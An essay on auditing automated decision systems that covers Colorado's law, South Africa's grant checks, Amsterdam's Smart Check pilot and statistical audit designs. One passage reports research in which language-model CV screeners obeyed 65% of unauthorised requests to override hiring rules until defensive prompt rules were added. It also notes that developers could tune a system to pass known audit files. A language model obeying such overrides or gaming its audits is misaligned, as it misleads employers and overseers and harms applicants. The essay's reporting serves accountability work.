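Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, among other areas. After an adverse decision, a company has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. The person affected can then ask which version of the software the company used and what kinds of data went into it, have wrong facts corrected, and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

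The act defines human review well. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the primary evidence rather than default to the software's output. The reviewer must also be able to find out the principal factors behind that output. The person appealing has no such right under the act. She may learn that the insurer used her medical records but not that a missing scan report decided her case. Thornhill's comment proposes requiring reasons specific to each decision, which would close this gap.

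The act has other gaps. It excludes technology for preventing fraud, so a model like Amsterdam's might fall outside it. Companies can withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

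In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay Colorado's law. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1, 2027 as the starting date for both that law and California's rules on automated decisions. Colorado's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the same day. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations."

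Almost nothing in these laws requires an owner to show before launch that its explanations will be any good. Colorado moved further from such a requirement this year, when a new act removed the duties to complete impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Those duties were in a 2024 law that never took effect. California's rules require a risk assessment, as Bauer and colleagues note, and the GDPR requires one before some kinds of automated processing begin. But an organisation can complete a GDPR assessment without publishing it or testing whether anyone can use its explanations.

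### South Africa's social grant

A court case in South Africa shows how long people can wait when a decision system is examined only after it has made its decisions. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with almost no income. The government introduced it in 2020 and made applications online-only in 2022. Software searches government databases for applicants and gets the total deposited in their accounts that month from their banks. If deposits exceed R624, the applicant gets nothing.

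Judge Leonard Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria found these checks unconstitutional. Anyone could understand them without a special tool. The bank check, for example, is a single comparison, so requiring readable models would have changed nothing. The fault was that the software treated every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money that applicants were holding for relatives. The databases were also out of date, as both sides accepted, and still listed people who were no longer active on them.

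The appeal process could not correct these mistakes, because applicants were not allowed to submit new evidence. A woman whose brother had paid his rent money into her account could know why she had been turned down and still be unable to prove that the money wasn't hers. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

Twala also asked for the kind of justification that Selbst and Barocas have in mind. He quoted an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government agency must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for choosing a policy. The government accepted that about 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for 10.5 million, and he concluded that it was using the checks to keep numbers and spending down. The Treasury argued that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud and no other method could prove people's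 income as reliably. Twala accepted the need for protection but rejected the method. His order would let people apply at an office, count only regular income, and allow new evidence on appeal.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the government's lawyer warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to process the roughly 15 million applicants on the system. He admitted that outdated databases can exclude people wrongly, but said those people can appeal and have the information corrected. The organisations that brought the case put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. When people can't submit evidence, a high rejection rate is little evidence of whether their appeals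 had merit.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by November 25. About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has paused its plans for a permanent replacement until the judgment. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, says in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. A fairly cheap check before launch would have helped. The agency could have taken a few hundred bank statements, asked the account holders what each deposit was for, and counted how many people the software would have wrongly excluded.

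### A standard that can be tested before launch

An owner can also test the system's explanations before anyone depends on them. In a workable test, the owner sets a pass mark in advance, and an independent person uses an explanation to predict which changes to a case would alter the decision. The explanation is good enough for its stated purpose if the person's success rate is above the pass mark.

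The idea has precedents. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing explanations through people's predictions in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* suggests that, where a system's factors are hard to describe, companies may need to publish examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment is broadly consistent with these proposals, but no law sets a pass mark for explanations.

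An explanation's purpose determines who should make the predictions. If a refusal letter is meant to help doctors fix a request, the test should use doctors who had no part in building the system. Explanations for auditors can include more technical detail.

The pass mark should rise with the severity of a wrong decision and with how hard it is to reverse, because an appeal can repair less of the damage. The marks below are illustrations, and a regulator or the owner's board would have to choose the real ones. As in Saparning's proposal, the lower end of the 95% interval has to reach the mark:

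$$\text{lower end} = \frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of correct predictions, *n* is the number of predictions and *z* is 1.96.

| If the decision is wrong | Example | Pass mark | Correct predictions needed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm, quickly reversed | An employee rereads a file for nothing | 70% | 153 |
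| Serious harm, mostly reversible | A benefit payment arrives a month late | 80% | 172 |
| Serious harm, hard to reverse | A patient goes without cancer treatment | 90% | 189 |

### An example with 200 edited cases

Suppose an insurer wants its system to decide cancer treatment requests and send doctors letters explaining its refusals. The board sets the passing score at 90%. An auditor takes 200 different files, changes one fact in each, and runs both versions several times to see whether the usual decision changes. The auditor prepares more edits than needed and selects them so that half the edits of each kind changed the decision. Otherwise, someone could score well by always predicting no change.

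Twenty independent doctors each receive ten files with the original decision, the letter and the proposed edit, and predict whether the edit will change the decision. Another twenty do the same without the letter. The second group is essential because a knowledgeable person can often predict a system's behaviour without any explanation, much as the AI predictors did in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

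| Fact that the auditor changed | Edits | Correct with the letter | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical fact that the letter mentions | 90 | 84 | 66 |
| A clinical fact that the letter doesn't mention | 60 | 51 | 45 |
| The price, which the rules exclude | 50 | 27 | 28 |
| All | 200 | 162 (81%) | 139 (70%) |

The letters clearly help, but they fail the 90% mark because the lower end of the interval for 162 correct predictions is only 75%, which is well short of it. That would be enough for the 70% mark, so the insurer could still use the letters to help staff choose which files to reread.

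The problem is in the price row. The letters never mention price, so doctors assumed that it made no difference, and they were wrong about nearly every file where it did. Using price also violates the coverage rules, so the insurer would have to fix this even if the total had reached 189. The insurer could remove prices from the files before the model reads them, then repeat the test on 200 new files.

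If the letters still miss the mark, the insurer has four options:

- Narrow the use. The letters may be reliable for one common treatment with clear criteria. The auditor should confirm this on fresh files, because anyone who searches through enough treatments will find one that did well by chance.
- Choose a simpler model. The language model could extract facts, such as the size of a tumour, and a published rule could make the decision. The letter would then state the rule, and a doctor could check the extracted facts against the file.
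- Require a human decision. A clinician would judge the file before seeing any recommendation, as Mello and colleagues want for complex requests. Someone who only confirms the system's refusals doesn't count.
- Don't deploy. The insurer keeps its present procedure, whose own errors it should measure too.

The test applies to the explanation people will actually receive, so a readable model doesn't pass automatically. An auditor with the curves of Amsterdam's benefit model could calculate nearly every result, but an applicant told only "housing situation" in a letter could not.

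### Objections to the standard

The most important objection is that a system's decisions can be predictable without being justified. A rule that refuses treatment to everyone over 80 would score 100%, and so might South Africa's bank check, if the letters stated the R624 limit. Meeting the standard therefore shows only that people know what a decision depends on. The owner still has to defend the objective, the trade-off and the use of each factor separately.

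Being able to predict a model's outputs also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its outputs better but were worse at catching its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to process. An insurer that relies on reviewers to catch wrong refusals should test that ability separately, by planting wrong refusals among the cases they review.

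The score also depends on the edits. If the owner chose them, they could change only facts that the letters mention, which would have raised the result in the example to 93%. The auditor should choose the kinds of edit, withhold them from the owner until the test, and report the results for each kind separately. Changing one fact at a time will still miss some combinations.

Agencies may object that an explanation that helps people predict a system's decisions also helps them cheat. This is a fair concern about fraud models, since an applicant who knows that a recent move raises her score might hide the move. The agency could give the full explanation only to auditors and test it on them. But the test would then show only that auditors understand the system, and the agency would need to give applicants another way to find and correct mistakes.

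London could reply that the standard is stricter for software than for people. Doctors' stated reasons might not meet it either, and a strict standard could keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do. If clinicians wrongly refuse 8 of every 100 valid requests and the new system wrongly refuses 4, rejecting the system because of its letters would harm four more patients per hundred valid requests. The insurer can avoid much of this harm by letting the system approve requests on its own and sending everything else to a clinician. Patients rarely need to contest an approval, so evidence of the system's accuracy is enough for approvals.

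## Live trials before launch and repeat audits after it

Evidence of a system's accuracy usually comes from old files, but a system that did well on those can do badly on new ones. This happened with Smart Check, Amsterdam's benefit model with 15 inputs. Anyone could read the model, and the city tested it for bias more thoroughly than most owners do, but it failed on live applications.

### Smart Check's training and first test

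Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, Pulitzer Center reports. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

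The city admitted that its label "worth investigating" left room for subjective judgment. A test against the same labels would count any bias the model had learned from them as correct.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few system owners do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

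### Why one model can be both fair and unfair

Lighthouse Reports published several measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
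| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants with faultless applications were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants with faultless ones, even though the model's flags were more often right for non-Dutch applicants.

Most of this conflict comes from the base rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, against 60% of the others. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *e* the share of its flags that are wrong, and *c* the share of its warranted cases that the model catches. The share of blameless people whom the model flags is then

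$$w = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{e}{1-e} \times c$$

For Dutch applicants this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26, and for non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44. If the city had made *e* and *c* equal for both groups, the first factor would still differ, so a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still be 1.67 times as likely to get a flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that scores that predict reoffending face the same conflict when base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) adds that calibrated scores can't have the same average in two groups with different base rates.

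Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. That goes further than the proofs, which only rule out equality on every measure at once. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at the same time. The base rates may also be partly wrong. If caseworkers labelled some non-Dutch applicants unfairly, the true share of wrong flags in that group was higher than 33.33%.

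The city chose to equalise the measure in the table's last row because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. That aim is reasonable, but the measure depends on what share of the group warrants investigation. If 90% did, the model could flag every blameless member and the figure would still be only 10%.

### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

To reduce the gap between nationalities, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who hadn't, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and warranting investigation.

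The gap nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that disparity grew. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting could also leave the model unfair to particular combinations of people, such as women with a migration background.

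In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Before the results were in, the city made three claims for the model in its Algorithm Register entry.

| Claim before the pilot | Result of the pilot |
|---|---|
| It treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics | It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants |
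| It identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do | It was about as good as staff |
| It leads to fewer needless investigations | Investigations increased |

The bias had reversed and now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' errors in the earlier comparison. Accounts differ on whether the pilot had a comparison group. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city couldn't tell whether the model was more or less biased than caseworkers would have been in the same months.

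The low threshold probably explains why there were more needless investigations, and the city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero. The correction may also have worked better on the old cases than on the new ones. The model's curves couldn't settle this, because they don't show who will apply. A second silent test, using the reweighted model on new applications, might have revealed the problem before it affected anyone.

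The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. It shelved the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias nobody had corrected. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. That's a fair question about the bias, but the city had reason enough to stop because the model also led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably.

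### Designing a trial

In a silent trial, the system processes new cases as they arrive, but staff make decisions as usual without seeing its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against what was actually true of the patients in the clinic where the trial ran.

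Establishing the right answer for each case takes some care. *The silent trial*, which describes a test of a model for detecting blocked kidneys, counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but whether a patient has surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the patient's wishes. Likewise, a trial of a benefit model shouldn't treat the caseworker's decision as the right answer. Independent experts should judge the files, including some that the system didn't flag, without seeing the score or the decision.

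McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals lack local evidence of how well AI performs and whether it is fair and safe. London is the philosopher who would accept good evidence of results in place of an explanation. Such evidence is still rare. HealthDay (2026) reports research finding that only three of 1,357 medical AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

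A silent trial can't show how staff will use the output, so the next stage needs a comparison group. The agency randomly assigns new applications either to caseworkers alone or to caseworkers with the system, and the same experts judge both sets. Any change in the mix of applicants during the trial then affects both groups. A trial the size of Amsterdam's pilot would give only rough estimates. If caseworkers received 800 applications and flagged 7% of them, there would be 56 flags. If half were right, the 95% interval for the share of correct flags would run from 37% to 63%, so the trial could easily miss a moderate improvement.

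The human reviewers need testing too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, cites an experiment in which biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. The paper adds that reviewers need a defined checking task, besides the evidence and authority that Colorado's law requires.

To measure how much reviewers rely on the system, an auditor can give two groups of clinicians the same 100 valid treatment requests. One group sees only the files, and the other also sees a recommendation to refuse. If the first group refuses 8 and the second refuses 30, the recommendations caused about 22 wrongful refusals. The auditor should mix these files with many others that carry correct recommendations, because reviewers who expect wrong recommendations will check more carefully than usual.

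The owner should also decide in advance what will end the trial. For example:

- One death or other irreversible injury caused by the system stops it immediately.
- Wrongful refusals above the agreed limit in any group stop it, once the lower end of the 95% interval is above that limit.
- If the system is no better than the existing process at the planned end, the owner doesn't launch it.

Frequent checks need a stricter statistical test. If an auditor tests each week's new cases with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64%. Using a 0.25% chance each week keeps the 20-week chance below 5%. The rules also have to take precedence over the launch date, and they didn't when WISeR started in Ohio with unfinished software.

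The people the system will affect should help set the limits. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the US and UK could choose faster decisions by AI that came with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were less willing to accept this than other people. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A council that doesn't ask applicants what they would accept is therefore likely to misjudge it.

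### Utah's staged release

Since January 2026, Utah has tested an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and a third phase follows.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, doctors disagreed with six or seven renewals that the system would have made. Some of these disagreements may have been harmless differences of opinion. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

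Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state replied that doctors still review every recommendation in the first phase. That protects patients for now, but it doesn't show that the phase is large enough to justify removing the doctors. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the phase averages little more than one patient per drug. Fortune (2026) instead describes the rule as 250 renewals for each category of medication, which would be much stronger evidence.

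### How many cases a trial needs

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a trial of 300 cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. A system that decides 20,000 cases a year could then make about 200 serious mistakes a year. One failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

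To show that an insurer's system wrongly refuses fewer than about 1% of valid requests, the auditor needs 300 valid requests. Requests that deserved refusal don't count towards the 300.

Small groups need separate samples. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and finding no failures among 15 people is compatible with a failure rate of 18%. Random sampling would take about 6,000 cases to find 300 members of the group, whereas an extra sample drawn from that group alone would take only 300.

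Galdón-Clavell (2026) encountered this problem in *Applied and Filtered* at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. She analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022, of which only 285 involved non-binary candidates. The agency shortlisted 10 of these (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of pairings involving men. If the 285 pairings were independent, the 95% interval would run from 1.9% to 6.3%, so the sample is large enough to show a gap but not to measure it precisely. The real uncertainty is greater because one candidate can appear in several pairings.

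Averages can hide problems in large groups too. Women were 51.5% of Barcelona Activa's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so an auditor who looked only at overall hiring would have found nothing wrong. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.

### Why evidence ages

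Even a large, careful trial measures only past performance. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies software that approves a payment, blocks it or sends it to an analyst. Deng proves that past audits and current scores can't by themselves guarantee today's error rate, because the records so far could be identical whether today's automatic decisions are all right or all wrong. The system's owner therefore has to assume some limit on how fast the error rate can rise.

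Deng multiplies that assumed rate of change by the average age of the evidence and adds the result to the statistical upper limit on errors. The software may act alone only if the total stays within the permitted error rate. When the audits found no errors, the number needed for a single check at 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\bigl(1-(\alpha - L \times \text{age})\bigr)}$$

rounded up, where *α* is the permitted error rate and *L* the fastest rise the owner considers possible. Suppose an insurer permits 1% wrongful refusals and assumes the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month.

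| Average age of the evidence | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| New | 299 |
| 3 months | 427 |
| 6 months | 748 |
| 9 months | 2,995 |
| 10 months or more | No number is enough |

Choosing *L* is the weak point. The owner can't work it out from the system's scores, because two months with the same pattern of scores can have different error rates. In simulations of systems just above the permitted error rate, setting *L* to half the true rate of change meant that systems were wrongly authorised up to 61% of the time. An owner who wants to keep a system running has a reason to choose a low value, so someone else should approve it.

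Deng's test on records of online payments shows how the rule works. For one day, the evidence was 6,643 audited payments, which were 15 days old on average and included 85 errors. The upper limit on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the permitted 2%, so the software could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. The true error rate among those 2,777 was 1.48%. However, this calculation assumed that the error rate did not change over time. If it could have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the evidence would have been too old.

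The payments were real, but Deng simulated the audits and the delays in learning the truth, so the test doesn't show how analysts would behave. Most benefit agencies also have far fewer cases. Amsterdam's whole pilot covered about a quarter as many applications as the audits behind that one day's approval, so an agency of its size would have to accept a looser limit or leave more decisions to staff.

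### Changes that should void an approval

Some changes to a system immediately make earlier evidence about it unreliable. Roy and colleagues argue that a new model, prompt, output format, screening rule or set of permissions can alter the behaviour that justified a launch. Their experiments with four language models and 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs support this.

The researchers asked each model to score CVs out of 100 and, separately, to make yes-or-no decisions, then looked for the cutoff score that best matched those decisions. It was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. An employer that switched models but kept a cutoff of 60 could therefore be applying a very different standard. The order of the CVs also mattered. When the stronger of two CVs came first, two of the models chose it less than half the time.

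Instructions made an even larger difference. Without rules about who could override the hiring criteria, the models obeyed 65% of requests from unauthorised users to shortlist an unqualified candidate. Adding such rules reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text to distinguish it from the model's instructions reduced it further. An employee who deleted those rules while tidying the prompt could undo the protection without changing the model.

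| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same score can mean something different | Everything |
| Prompt | One sentence can change decisions | Borderline files under the old and new versions, and attempts to override the rules |
| Threshold | The system flags different people and accepts a different trade-off | Errors in each group at the new threshold, with a new signed approval |
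| Population | The base rate or the typical case has changed | A new random sample of live cases |
| Payment rule | The vendor profits from different decisions | Decisions that have become more profitable, including uncontested refusals |

Correcting a spelling mistake in a letter template doesn't need a full audit, but the owner shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as minor. One solution is a standard set of a few hundred files that the owner reruns after every update. If more decisions change than usually do when the same version runs twice, the auditor examines the update. Some of the files should stay secret, or developers may adjust the system until it passes.

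### Yearly audits, triggered audits and random checks

Barcelona's data show why triggers for repeat audits aren't enough. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too. Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether the process had become fairer or different people had applied. If only software changes had triggered audits, there might have been none in those five years.

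| | Fixed yearly audit | Audit triggered by change |
|---|---|---|
| Finds gradual changes | Yes, but up to a year late | Only if someone monitors the population |
| Finds the effect of a new prompt | Up to a year late | Before the new prompt is in use |
| Who decides when to audit | The calendar | Often the owner, who may call a change minor |
| Main weakness | The system can change the day after | The owner may not know that anything has changed |

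That last weakness is common with bought software. Barcelona Activa's analysts searched for candidates on TalentClue, a platform whose vendor didn't share its matching logic or fairness tests. A buyer can't retest after a change it doesn't know about, so the contract should require notice of changes and a chance to test the new version before it goes live.

Galdón-Clavell wants continuous monitoring as well as both kinds of audit. She works for Eticas, an auditing company that could profit from more frequent checks, but the arithmetic supports her. Suppose a fault makes 3% of decisions wrong. A random sample of 100 decisions each month has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake in the first month. A yearly audit of 1,200 decisions takes the same work and measures the error rate more precisely. But if the fault arises at a random time in the year, the audit finds it an average of six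 months later.

The monthly sample has to cover every kind of outcome, including approvals and cases the system never flagged. Otherwise, a model retrained on the results may repeat its old mistakes. For a benefit system, experts can re-examine the sampled files without consequences for applicants, as Amsterdam's experts did in 2022.

Checking takes staff time, which automation is supposed to save. If a person needs 30 to 60 minutes for a treatment request, checking 100 requests a month takes 50 to 100 hours. Auditing fewer cases doesn't always save time, though. In Deng's online-payment data, auditing 5% of cases meant staff reviewed 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to let the software decide more of them. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, while auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

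Owners also have to plan for periods when staff must review more cases than usual. In card-payment data, staff reviewed 46% of cases on average, but had to review all of them in some periods because the evidence no longer justified automation. Deng's rule sends decisions back to people whenever that happens. This is a sensible default for benefits and treatment requests too, but it works only if the agency still employs enough people who can decide cases without the system.
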